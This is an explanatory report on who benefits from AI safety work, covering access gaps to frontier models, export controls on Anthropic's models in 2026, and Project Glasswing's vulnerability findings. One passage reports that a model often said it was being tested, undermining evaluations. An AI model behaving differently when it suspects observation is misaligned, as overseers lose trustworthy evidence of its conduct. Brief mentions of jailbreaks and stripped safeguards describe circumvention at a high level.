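# Who benefits from AI safety work: civil society and people without access to the most capable AI systems

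## What does it mean to benefit from AI safety work?

AI safety is research and practice that aims to prevent or reduce harm from artificial intelligence. People in the field train AI models to behave well, test them for dangerous abilities, stop criminals from exploiting them, and use them for defensive purposes such as repairing insecure software. Most of the work concerns general-purpose AI systems, such as chatbots and coding agents, which can do a wide range of tasks. Companies do much of this work, alongside government institutes, universities and non-profit groups.

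Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and many people cannot use them. Developers charge for some and restrict others to approved organisations or their own staff. The access gap is the difference between what users of frontier models can do and what everyone else can do. AI still affects people without access, since a fraudster can use a model against somebody who has never used a chatbot. Whether AI safety work protects a person is therefore a separate question from whether that person can use the models.

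A safety benefit is the harm that safety work prevents, measured by comparison with the same AI without that work rather than with a world without AI. In a hypothetical example, fraudsters cheat 2 people in 100 each year without AI, 6 in 100 with unguarded AI, and 4 in 100 once developers add safeguards (the training, filters and monitoring that stop a model from giving harmful help). The safeguards protect 2 people in 100, but fraud is still more common than it was before AI. The remaining harm matters most for people who do not use AI, because they get fewer of its other benefits to offset it.

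### The narrow and the broad sense of "AI safety"

*What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) argues that a research project counts as AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. This broad usage covers harms ranging from a biased hiring tool to a catastrophe. A narrower usage, common among researchers, reserves the term wholly or mainly for catastrophic risks from future systems. The paper objects to the narrow usage because a field's boundary affects which projects get priority and which experts governments listen to, so a harm outside the boundary can go unattended even when it would be cheap to reduce. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of mostly peer-reviewed research, also warns that people who doubt the catastrophic predictions may come to resist safety measures in general.

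There are also reasons to define AI safety narrowly. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) limited the second *International AI Safety Report* to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They reasoned that high uncertainty there makes careful analysis especially valuable, and that other bodies, including a United Nations scientific panel, could cover the rest. This left out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impacts, all of which the 2025 edition had addressed. Several of those harms fall on people who never chose to use AI, and researchers dispute which harms should come first. Below, "AI safety" has the broad sense, and "severe risks" refers to the narrow one.

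Even the broad sense has limits. Harding and Kirk-Giannini exclude much of the work on who may legitimately hold power over AI, on justice for people AI has already harmed, and on using AI to help people flourish. A free AI tutor, for example, may help a child a great deal without providing a safety benefit.

### Four kinds of safety work

Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, sort technical safety research mostly by stage: assessing risks, developing the system, controlling it after release, and making society resilient to what still goes wrong. They made resilience a separate area in 2026 because growing misuse and malfunction had shown that prevention was not enough. Sorting the work by purpose instead makes it easier to see whom it protects.

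Safety work starts with making a model behave well. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) defines safety as a system's avoidance of unintended harm and treats deliberate attack as a separate subject. The user is usually the first to gain. According to the Singapore Consensus, language models have played a part in suicides, sometimes by affirming a vulnerable person's harmful beliefs. A model that does not flatter its users is safer for them. Other people can gain as well. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) describes speech-to-text tools that put invented medical treatments into patients' records. The doctor was the user, but the error affected the patient. If a highly capable model escaped its developer's control, the harm could reach everyone, so work that prevents this protects everyone.

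Misuse prevention protects other people from the user. Developers filter dangerous material out of training data, train models to refuse certain requests and watch accounts for signs of abuse. Honest users gain little from these measures and may occasionally have a reasonable request refused. The measures instead benefit third parties, such as a woman whose photograph somebody wanted to turn into a fake nude, or the whole public if the request concerned a biological weapon. But they protect potential victims only if the attacker can't turn to a less guarded model that is capable enough for the task. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model, and Bengio and colleagues note that its safeguards are relatively easy to remove.

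Testing and auditing protect people indirectly, because somebody has to act on the results. The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio and colleagues, describes how several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 after tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Those tests may have protected everybody, but a test of how a chatbot answers medical questions in English does much less for someone who asks in Yoruba. Tests can also mislead. Apollo Research, which evaluates models, found that Anthropic's Claude 4.6 so often said it was being tested that the results were not reliable evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

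The fourth kind is AI for defence, where a capable model is the protective tool. Software security is the clearest case. According to the Singapore Consensus, new models have raised the number of real-world flaws found in some critical software by over 1,000%. Those with access to the model can fix their own systems first. Everyone else who relies on the same software benefits later, if its maker releases a fix and the people who run the software install it. Because attackers could use the same ability, a developer has a reason to restrict access to the model, which leaves people without access dependent on those who have it.

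### Public goods and spillover protection

Economists use the concept of a public good to describe benefits that reach people who did not pay for them. Under the standard definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods*, a public good is both non-rivalrous, meaning one person's use leaves no less for others, and non-excludable, meaning nobody can keep others from using it.

Preventing a pandemic is a public good. If a company that sells synthetic DNA screens its orders and prevents an outbreak by refusing one for a dangerous virus, a village with no electricity is protected along with everyone else. The village can't be excluded for not paying, and protecting it doesn't make any other village less safe.

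A well-behaved assistant behind a paywall is what economists call a club good, like a cinema. One subscriber's use of its honest, careful answers barely reduces what is available to others, but the company can shut out anyone who does not pay. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) argues that the safety of AI systems is non-excludable because a person need not pay to benefit from a system's safe operation. This is true for bystanders, but not for users when the safer system is the one that costs money.

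*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a world free of AI catastrophes, which would be a public good, from the resources that might secure it. A company or state can often keep computing power, specialists and testing methods to itself. A state may want to do so because some safety techniques also make models more capable.

Spillover protection is a safety benefit that reaches people who do not use the system concerned. Public goods produce spillovers, but not every spillover is a public good. In the encyclopedia's example, a beekeeper's bees pollinate the orchard next door, but this does not mean that everyone benefits or that nobody could cut the benefit off. Much protection from AI is probably also local. If one hospital secures its computers, its patients are safer, including those who have never used an AI system, but patients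 at an unsecured hospital in the next town are no safer than before.

Markets tend to undersupply public goods. The encyclopedia's example involves two people, but the same reasoning applies to two AI companies. Suppose a shared safety test costs 150 and is worth 100 to each company. Its combined value is 200, so it is worth having. If they split the cost, each pays 75 and comes out 25 ahead. If only one pays, that company loses 50 while the other gains 100. Each company does better by not paying, because it gains 100 instead of 25 if the other pays and avoids a loss of 50 if the other doesn't, so neither pays and the test isn't made.

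Blomquist and colleagues expect this problem in AI safety because a company bears the cost of a safety measure but cannot capture all of the benefit. The problem should be mildest where customers notice the result, as they do with a reliable assistant, because the company can charge them for it. It cannot charge strangers who will never learn that they needed protection, so companies left to themselves can be expected to underspend most on what non-users need. Law and reputation counteract this underspending. So does self-interest on a large enough scale. For example, a rich state may pay to prevent a pandemic for its own citizens' sake and also protect the rest of the world.

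People also cannot opt out of a public good or choose how much of it to have. If a few companies and governments decide how much risk of catastrophe is tolerable, everyone lives with that level of risk, including people who would have asked for more caution. A group of Chinese and Western scientists declared AI safety a public good in the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024). Blomquist and colleagues see some use in the label but warn that it can spread responsibility too widely, even though a handful of developers and states have most of the power to make AI safe.

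### Ways of lacking access

People can lack access to frontier models for quite different reasons, and one person may have several of them at once.

- They have no internet connection, or no device on which to use a model.
- They are online but use only free or older models, because of the price or because they do not know what the newer ones can do.
- They can open a frontier model, but it works poorly in their language. The developer may not know how poorly, since François and colleagues found multilingual safety tests scarce.
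- They live in a country that the company does not serve, or to which a government restricts exports. Blomquist and colleagues warned in March 2025 that new American limits on AI technology transfer could split the world into "haves" and "have-nots".
- They lack permission. No subscription buys a model that its developer reserves for approved organisations. Developers also use their most capable models internally before anyone outside can.

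A subsidy would help with the second of these but not the last. AI adoption in early 2026 was above 50% in some countries and probably below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. People who don't use AI avoid some risks, such as being flattered or misled by a chatbot, but they still face the risks that other people's use creates.

People with no access to an AI system can still be protected by work done with it. Teresa, an imagined example, is 71 and has never been online. Her local hospital keeps its records on software that thousands of other hospitals also use. An engineer in another country uses a restricted AI model to find a flaw in that software. The maker issues a repair, and the hospital installs it. Although Teresa never hears about the repair, it keeps out a gang that would have locked the hospital's computers in the week of her operation.

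Daniel pays for a frontier model that refuses to make sexual images of real people. A former classmate downloads an open-weight image model, removes its safeguards and uses Daniel's holiday photographs to make sexual images of him. Daniel's subscription doesn't protect him, because the frontier model's safeguards restrain only the people who use that model.

But Teresa's protection depended on others. If the hospital had put off installing the repair, she would have lost that protection without knowing she ever had it.

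### Civil society

Teresa is not a customer of any AI company, so she has no subscription to cancel, and she cannot check the hospital's software. Civil society organisations are among the few bodies that might act for her. CIVICUS, a global alliance of such groups, defines civil society in *Enabling Environment* as "the arena, outside of the family, the state, and the market" where people act to advance shared interests. *Who and what is 'civil society?'* (Jezard, 2018) quotes the World Bank's list, which includes community groups, charities, labour unions, indigenous and faith-based groups, professional associations and foundations.

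This report defines a civil society organisation as a non-profit body independent of government and business. Rights groups, consumer groups, think tanks and campaigns can all qualify. In practice, the term is used more broadly. The civil society reviewers of the 2026 *International AI Safety Report* included both the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, and NASSCOM, the trade association that represents India's technology businesses.

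These organisations have three main tasks in AI safety. Advocacy means pressing governments and companies to change laws or conduct. Public-interest oversight means scrutinising AI developers, and the governments that supervise them, on the public's behalf. Direct help means giving people protection they can use now, for instance by securing a small clinic's computers or helping someone in Daniel's position get a website to remove the pictures.

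## How wide is the gap in access to the most capable AI systems?

In the second quarter of 2026, about 19% of the world's working-age people used generative AI, which produces text, images or code on request. This figure is a reasonable guide to how many people use AI at all, but a poor guide to who can use the most capable systems, because it counts someone who asked a free chatbot for a recipe the same as an engineer who ran a frontier model all day. Access to the most capable systems also depends on what people can pay, how long they wait for cheaper models to catch up, and whether a company or government allows them access.

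### Use by country

Microsoft estimated the 19% by taking anonymised data from its own software and adjusting for each country's population, devices and internet access. The estimate may be less accurate where most people go online by phone and rarely use Microsoft products. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) covered the second half of 2025, and its *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) covered the first quarter of 2026. The Chinese technology site IT之家 (IT Home) reported the second-quarter results in September in *微软报告* (2026).

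| Share of working-age people using generative AI | World | Global North | Global South | Difference (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2025 | 16.3% | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 17.8% | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 18.8% | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

Microsoft describes a widening divide in AI use between the Global North (roughly the world's richer countries) and the Global South (roughly the poorer ones). The gap grew by two percentage points over the period, but the ratio of North to South use hardly changed because use grew at nearly the same proportional rate in both groups. In the latest quarter, use grew slightly faster in the South (5.2%) than in the North (4.7%).

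The three averages also imply that about four-fifths of working-age people live in the Global South, as do roughly two-thirds of AI users, despite the lower rate of use there. Many people in rich countries don't use AI either. In the United States, home to several of the leading developers, 33% of working-age people used generative AI in the second quarter, compared with more than 70% in the United Arab Emirates. Some Americans could easily use AI but choose not to, so usage figures overstate how many people lack access.

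In poorer countries the obstacles are more basic. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report*, from November 2025, estimated that nearly four billion people lacked the electricity, internet connection or computing that AI requires. It found that the divide widened sharply in countries where output per person was below $20,000 a year. Language also had an effect. In countries such as Malawi and Laos, where most people speak languages with little digital text for models to learn from, AI use was lower even after Microsoft adjusted for income and internet access.

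Developers can reduce language barriers without waiting for new electricity infrastructure. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) attributes part of the fast growth in AI use in South Korea, Thailand and Japan to models' improvements in Asian languages. Other obstacles take longer to remove. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* also identifies weak skills, management and institutions as obstacles, and these can keep a clinic or a school from getting much out of a model that it is free to use.

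None of these figures separates frontier models from older or smaller ones. The share of people who use a frontier model must be below 19%, but Microsoft's data do not show how far below.

### Use at work

Surveys of employees give a better idea of how much people use AI. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports on a web survey of randomly sampled American employees in August 2026, in which 53% used AI at work at least a few times a year, 32% at least a few times a week, and 16% every day. The 53% is not comparable with Microsoft's 33% for the United States, because Gallup left out people without jobs and counted very occasional use.

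Daily AI use was highest in technology (44%), finance (29%) and professional services (24%), and ranged from 8% to 17% in the seven other industries. Jones (2026), in *AI Benefits at Work Unevenly Distributed*, reports from another Gallup survey that workers who used AI were more likely to hold good jobs already. People in worse jobs therefore have less chance to learn the tools at an employer's expense.

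Access to AI often depends on a person's employer. About half of employees told Gallup that their organisation had integrated AI into its practices. Within those organisations, employees whose managers actively supported AI were 1.7 times as likely as others to use it frequently. Gallup concludes that this support increases use, but managers may also be more supportive of AI in jobs where it already works well.

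People in ordinary jobs who don't use AI may miss less than the usage figures suggest. In May 2026, 65% of employees in organisations with AI told Gallup that it had improved their productivity, but only 14% strongly agreed that it had transformed how work got done there. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) found in November that frequent users spent less time searching and writing, while most noticed no change in collaboration or mental effort. These findings reflect workers' own impressions, and the change is much larger for a minority than the average suggests.

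### Price

Among people who use AI, price affects which model they get and how much they can use it. Developers commonly offer free users a weaker model or limited use of a better one. Subscribers get better models and higher usage limits. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each charged about $20 a month for a basic plan and up to $200 for heavy use.

How affordable those prices are depends on income. A $20-a-month plan costs $240 a year, which is 0.4% of an annual income of $60,000 and 24% of an annual income of $1,000. The $200-a-month plan costs $2,400 a year, more than twice the lower income.

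Programmers and businesses often pay instead by the token, which is a word or part of a word that the model reads or writes, so the bill rises with the amount of work. A few questions to a chatbot use few tokens, but an agent that works on a large program for hours may use millions. A small charity and a bank may pay the same price per token and still have very unequal access, because the bank can afford to run a hundred agents at once.

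Open-weight models reduce the price of using capable AI. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared leading open-weight models with closed models, which people can use only through the developer's own service or its partners. At list prices per token, the open-weight models cost 30% to 60% as much as the closed ones. They scored two or three points lower on a broad index of ability, based on scores taken on 1 September 2026. A weaker model may need more attempts to finish a job, so the saving per job may be smaller than the saving per token.

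The largest open-weight models are free to download but need far more memory than an ordinary laptop has. Amazon Ergo, the leading American open-weight model in December 2026, has about 1.1 trillion parameters, which fill 550 gigabytes even when compressed to half a byte each. Most people who want to use such a model have to rent it from a company with the right machines. Small models are less capable than frontier models, but they can be useful and can run on a phone. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model on the phone itself, with no signal.

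### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

For people who depend on open-weight models, much of the access gap is a delay. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this delay by counting the days back to when a publicly available closed model first scored at least as high as each open-weight model, using an index that puts older and newer models on a common scale.

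On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with a score of 337. The best closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi's level 93 days earlier. Amazon Ergo scored 323, a level Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier. Kimi was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, but the lag grows by a day every day until another open-weight release shortens it.

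Other methods give longer delays. The research group Epoch AI used its own index of ability to estimate in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had been four months behind on average since January. Mozilla estimated a delay of about 4.4 months using data from METR, which measures the length of the tasks an AI model can complete half the time. A task's length is the time a skilled person would need to complete it.

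The task length that closed models can handle has doubled about every 5.5 months. By Mozilla's figure, closed models lead open-weight models by 4.4 months, so they can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long (2^(4.4/5.5)). When a closed model can manage 12-hour tasks, the best open-weight model should manage tasks of about seven hours. For a two-hour task, the difference may not matter.

The largest estimate comes from Håvard Ihle's *How far behind are open models?* (2026), which used 17 benchmarks and about 110 data points. Open models were roughly four to six months behind on tests with public questions and eight to ten months behind on tests with private ones. One likely reason for the difference is that developers can tune a model, deliberately or not, to public questions. If so, the longer delay is closer to what people would find on unfamiliar work, and the public indexes understate the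 gap.

All of these estimates count from the date a closed model became public, so they leave out the period when only its developer had it. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, but developers rarely publish the dates needed to work out how much earlier. One old case gives a rough idea of how long the period can be. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it seven months later, in March 2023.

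The two delays add up. Suppose a developer's staff use a model for three months before its release, and an open-weight equivalent appears four months after the release. People who rely on open weights are then seven months behind the staff, although the published lag is four. Outsiders can't measure the delay before release, so every published figure for the access gap probably understates how far they are behind people inside the laboratories.

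### Permission: the events of June 2026

Earlier in 2026, Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to a model called Mythos through Project Glasswing, a programme for defenders. It then released Fable to the public. Raschka's dates imply that Fable 5 became public on about 9 June. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Fable has the same underlying capabilities as Mythos but more safeguards.

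On 12 June, the US government sent Anthropic an export control directive. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive told the company to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. A US official confirmed to Bloomberg that the Commerce Department had sent the directive (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026).

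CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) notes that the directive did not order a general shutdown. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers, including Americans, saying it had to do so to ensure compliance. An online service does not ordinarily know its users' citizenship and cannot establish it from an address or a payment card. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), called the directive an escalation in the use of export controls and advised AI companies to consider whether they needed ways to establish nationality. Anthropic's older models stayed available, so customers lost only the newest capabilities.

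The government worried that hostile users could "jailbreak" the models, or get around their safeguards. Anthropic replied that the letter gave no details and that officials had described only a narrow technique, which was to ask Fable 5 to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. It said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. If Anthropic is right, the order did very little to hinder attackers while taking a useful tool away from defenders.

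However, Anthropic had a large commercial interest in that conclusion, and it conceded that probably no developer could make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks. It objected to the procedure, which it wanted to be transparent, set out in statute and based on technical facts, but it did not dispute that a government should be able to block an unsafe release. Without the government's evidence, customers who had lost access could not judge which side was right.

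Access came back in stages. In the last full week of June, the government allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to more than 100 US-based companies and federal agencies. On 30 June, 18 days after the directive, Anthropic announced that the government had relaxed the controls, and the company restored Fable 5 worldwide. By 1 July, Bove reports, both models were available again to their respective users. Mythos 5 was still limited to approved organisations, and the public had never had access to it.

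Anthropic was not alone in restricting a new model, since OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 a limited launch in the same month.

The June case shows that a lack of permission can block access even when the other causes of the gap are absent. The directive would have excluded a company in Nairobi with a fast connection, staff fluent in English and a paid subscription, as well as a Kenyan engineer living in San Francisco. The first organisations to regain access to a restricted model were all American, so foreign hospitals and banks that faced the same attackers had to wait or rely on what those organisations chose to share.

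### Is the gap widening?

Fewer American employees now go without AI at work, but those who do are further behind the people who use it most. *AI Use at Work Rises* (Kemp) reports an August 2025 Gallup survey of 23,068 American employees, in which 45% used AI at work at least a few times a year and 10% used it daily. A year later, the figures were 53% and 16%.

The evidence on open-weight models is less clear. Epoch AI put the average lag at three months in October 2025 and later at four. Ihle found the smallest gap in January 2025, around the release of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. But Raschka's index puts DeepSeek-R1 130 days behind at its release, twice as far as Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026. The choice of test evidently affects the trend as well as the size of the gap.

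Mozilla's analysis suggests the gap is closing, with the task length of open models doubling every 3.9 months, against 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. That is a long extrapolation from a short record, and Epoch AI's estimates moved in the opposite direction. Open-weight models seem to have stayed some months behind, with no settled trend.

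A constant delay can still produce a growing difference in what people can do. The closed model handles 12-hour tasks and the open one handles seven-hour tasks. If both task lengths double over the next 5.5 months, they will reach 24 hours and 14 hours. The delay and the ratio will be the same, but the difference will have grown from five hours of work to ten. This doesn't matter to somebody drafting a letter, but it could be serious for a hospital whose attackers can search its software for flaws with a better model than its own staff have.

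Permission to use restricted models is harder to track over time, since nobody publishes a regular count of who may use which model. The events of June gave the US government a larger part in deciding who may use them. As part of the settlement, Anthropic said it would give federal authorities its frontier models before release to test for weaknesses. This may make releases safer for everyone, but it also adds another group that sees new models before the public does, and the public would wait longer if a review took more time than planned.

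Restrictions like this do not keep general ability out of reach for long, though. By 4 November, less than five months after Washington barred foreigners from Fable 5, anyone with suitable machines could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored higher than Fable 5 on Raschka's index, a broad set of tests. The index does not specifically measure hacking skill, and Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards than Fable 5, may be more useful for security work than any public score indicates. Still, a clinic and a criminal gang can download the same model on the same day. The gang needs only one person who knows how to use it, whereas the clinic must find the flaws in its computer systems, fix them and keep the systems running.

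## Do early-access programmes for defenders protect people outside them?

An early-access programme lets selected organisations use a model that is not available to the public. In cybersecurity, it is meant to give defenders time to repair software before attackers get a model that is equally good at finding flaws. Outsiders can benefit from repairs to software that they and the members both use. Cybersecurity is a useful test of whether these programmes protect outsiders because people can count flaws, repairs and installations, though not the attacks that a repair prevented.

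### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to release the model to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model was better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic expected similar abilities to spread soon, including to people who would not use them safely. It had not yet built safeguards that could block the model's most dangerous outputs, so it offered the model to organisations that maintain important software so that they could search their own code first.

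The model had already found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. The model found another flaw in FFmpeg, which many programs use to play video, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. It also combined several flaws in Linux to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of a machine. The software's maintainers had patched all of these flaws by the time of the announcement. Linux runs most of the world's servers, so the Linux patches could protect people who had never heard of Anthropic.

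Glasswing's launch partners were mostly large technology companies, including Microsoft, Google, Apple, Amazon's cloud business and the chipmaker NVIDIA. The bank JPMorganChase, the non-profit Linux Foundation and security firms such as CrowdStrike also took part. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software brought the initial membership to roughly 50. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits for using the model and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations, which help protect software whose code anyone may inspect and reuse.

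On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including providers of power, water, healthcare and communications. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), it chose partners for which a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic, and a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. By then, the first members had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws.

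Choosing members this way tends to protect more people outside the programme, because a repair to software that 100 million people depend on can reach far more people than a repair to one firm's payroll system. But it does less for people who depend on specialised software. A company that makes pump controls for 300 small towns would rank low on this measure, even if an attack could leave those towns without water.

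Anthropic did not think Glasswing's 200 members were enough. It estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced security tools. Even if the number were only 200,000, Glasswing would have reached one in a thousand.

### Wider access since August

Anthropic has since widened access, partly by giving people the model's results without direct access to the model. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (Anthropic, August 2026) argues that direct access carries the greatest risk, because a malicious user can try to steer the model towards an attack. If a security product runs Mythos in the background and returns only a suggested patch, its user cannot ask for an exploit. Anthropic let its large business customers scan their own code with Mythos 5 in this way, and began working with security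 companies to build the model into products that hospitals and utilities already use.

In October, Anthropic also reorganised direct access. *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three tiers for security professionals whose identity and work the company has checked. Defense Access covers work such as responding to a break-in or analysing malicious software. Red Team Access adds authorised attacks on a client's systems to find weaknesses. Specialized Access has the fewest safeguards, and Anthropic reserves it for a limited group that includes the existing Glasswing members.

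The first tier, Defense Access, is still quite restrictive. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports a test of 50 cybersecurity tasks on another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5.5. The safeguards blocked all 50 tasks for ordinary users and 46 for users with Defense Access. They blocked none for users with Red Team Access, and the model completed 34, as many as it did without safeguards. According to Anthropic's support site, customers on individual and small-team plans are eligible for Defense Access, while organisations with an enterprise or programming account can apply for any tier. A small charity may therefore get permission to use Mythos but still be unable to use it for much of what a large security firm can.

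Other developers also offer their models to defenders. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic rolls out program for ‘long-term commitment’ to secure critical infrastructure*, reports that OpenAI supplies its technology to businesses and governments free of charge for defensive work. OpenAI's scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, has expanded to thousands of participants. Google's OSS-Fuzz instead automatically tests established open-source projects for flaws, so maintainers can benefit without qualifying for a restricted model. In October, Anthropic modelled its own free scanning service, OSS Scanner, on OSS-Fuzz.

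### From a flaw to an installed repair

When a model finds a software flaw, nobody is protected until several people have acted on it. After the model flags suspicious code, a reviewer checks that the flaw is real, serious and not already known. The finder then reports it privately to the software's maker, who writes and tests a patch. Finally, everyone who runs the software has to install the patch or have a device that does so automatically.

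The table follows 1,000 suspected flaws through these steps. The percentages are invented to show how the losses add up.

| Step | Share that gets through | Flaws remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers verify the flaw | 90% | 900 |
| The finder discloses it to the maker | 90% | 810 |
| The maker releases a patch | 60% | 486 |
| Phones that update themselves install the patch | 95% | 462 |
| Or: a rural water utility installs the patch | 10% | 49 |

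About 49% of the flaws get a patch. The phones are protected against 46% of the original flaws and the utility against 5%, even though the same model found the flaws and the same makers fixed them.

Improving the earlier steps would help the phones much more than the utility. If makers patched 90% of disclosed flaws instead of 60%, the phones' protection would rise from 46% to 69%, and the utility's from 5% to 7%. If the utility could install half of the patches instead of a tenth, its protection would rise to 24%, even if the model and the makers did no better. These percentages are the share of flaws fixed, which is not a measure of risk, because an attacker may need only one remaining flaw.

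Some repairs protect people without requiring them to install anything. When a bank fixes its own servers, all its customers are safer immediately. Repairs are slowest to protect people when they involve equipment that an operator can't easily switch off.

### When the finder makes a flaw public

Disclosure rules are meant to balance the maker's need for time to fix a flaw against the public's need to know about it. Anthropic explained in May that, by convention, the finder publishes a flaw 90 days after discovering it, or about 45 days after a patch becomes available if the maker finishes early. The delay gives users time to update before attackers can learn the details.

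This timetable suits people who update quickly. Suppose a maker releases a patch on day 60 and the details come out on day 105. A phone that updates itself on day 62 is safe well before then. A utility that takes three months to install the patch is exposed until day 150, and the flaw is public for the last 45 of those days. The credit-rating company Moody's found in October that exploited flaws typically take three months to patch. Publication helps defenders elsewhere, but it can temporarily make an attack on a slow operator more likely.

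Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* covers flaws that Anthropic itself finds in open-source software or in private code it has permission to test. Before it can reveal the details, Anthropic publishes a hash of each listed report, a digital fingerprint that doesn't reveal the contents but lets outsiders check later that the report has not changed. Glasswing's partners have looser obligations. In its launch announcement, Anthropic says only that they will share information and best practices with each other as far as they can.

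### How many of the flaws have patches?

In October, Anthropic reported at least 129,000 verified flaws from Glasswing for April to July. Its own scans of open-source software had found another 5,500 by October. It rated more than 33,000 of the total as high or critical severity, and The Hacker News quotes it as saying that this is probably an undercount because only some partners answered its survey. The figures show that the model finds a very large number of serious flaws, but they do not include how many of the partners' flaws have been patched, which matters more to people outside the programme.

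The public figures on patches cover only open-source software. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or suspected flaw that Claude produced, before anyone checks it. As of 2 November, Anthropic (2026) counted 37,966 candidates. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 (17%) and confirmed 6,009, or 94% of those they reviewed. Maintainers had received 5,087 reports and patched 629 flaws, equal to about 12% of the number of reports and 1.7% of the number of candidates.

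These rates are provisional because many maintainers are still working through the reports. By 22 May, maintainers had received 1,596 reports and patched 97 flaws, or 6%, according to an Anthropic count preserved by Openwall (2026), a site that hosts a security mailing list. The patched share has since doubled, but the number of reports without a known patch has tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,460.

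Between those dates, maintainers patched a little over three flaws a day. At that rate, they would need nearly four years to clear the November backlog, even if Anthropic sent no more reports. The real workload is smaller because some reports are false alarms or duplicates, and maintainers can fix the worst flaws first. Still, finding more flaws does little for the public while maintainers already have more than they can fix.

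Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, gives a harsher account in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), which counts only 217 fixes, 15 of them since early September. Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings in that same period. Garrity took these numbers from Anthropic's public ledger, which lists about a fifth of the findings and which the company updates in occasional batches. Garrity also traced 442 published flaw records to Anthropic by other means, about twice the number of fixes in the ledger. The count of 217 is therefore almost certainly too low, and slow record-keeping may explain some of the apparent stall since September. Even by Anthropic's own count of 629 fixes, most of the reported flaws have no known patch.

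The ledger also lists more than 1,600 findings as duplicates, up from two in September. Garrity had warned that the longer a finding waits, the more likely somebody else is to find the flaw first. A duplicate can be good for the public if the other finder got the flaw fixed, but it also means that others besides Anthropic can find these flaws, and they may include criminals.

Only two of the 442 flaws are known to have been used in attacks. Garrity takes this as evidence that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. It could equally mean that the flaws were patched before attackers could use them, which is the programme's purpose. To tell which explanation is right, researchers would need to compare these flaws with similar ones that nobody reported, but attackers have no reason to reveal which of those they know about.

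Lack of detail has been a complaint from early on. In June, the security expert Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, welcomed the number of discoveries but objected that almost none had a patch and that Anthropic expected people to trust it. The company now publishes much more about open-source flaws. The larger count, which comes from its partners, still depends on what they choose to tell it.

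### The work that falls on maintainers

Verification has slowed the process down because people have to do most of it. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that the company had found over 29,000 suspected vulnerabilities by October but had reviewed only about 6,000 by hand. The service, OSS Scanner, skips that review and sends the model's reports directly to maintainers who sign up. Each report explains the suspected flaw and how to reproduce it, and sometimes suggests a fix. Maintainers get warnings sooner but have to work out which ones are wrong.

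The amount of work involved seems to vary a lot. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers*, reports that professional testers checked 97 findings that an early version of the scanner had rated high or critical across 48 projects. Of these, 85 met Anthropic's criteria for disclosure, 11 were real but already known, and one was invalid. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, whose software encrypts much of the internet's traffic, said Anthropic's reports were as good as those from people and sometimes better.

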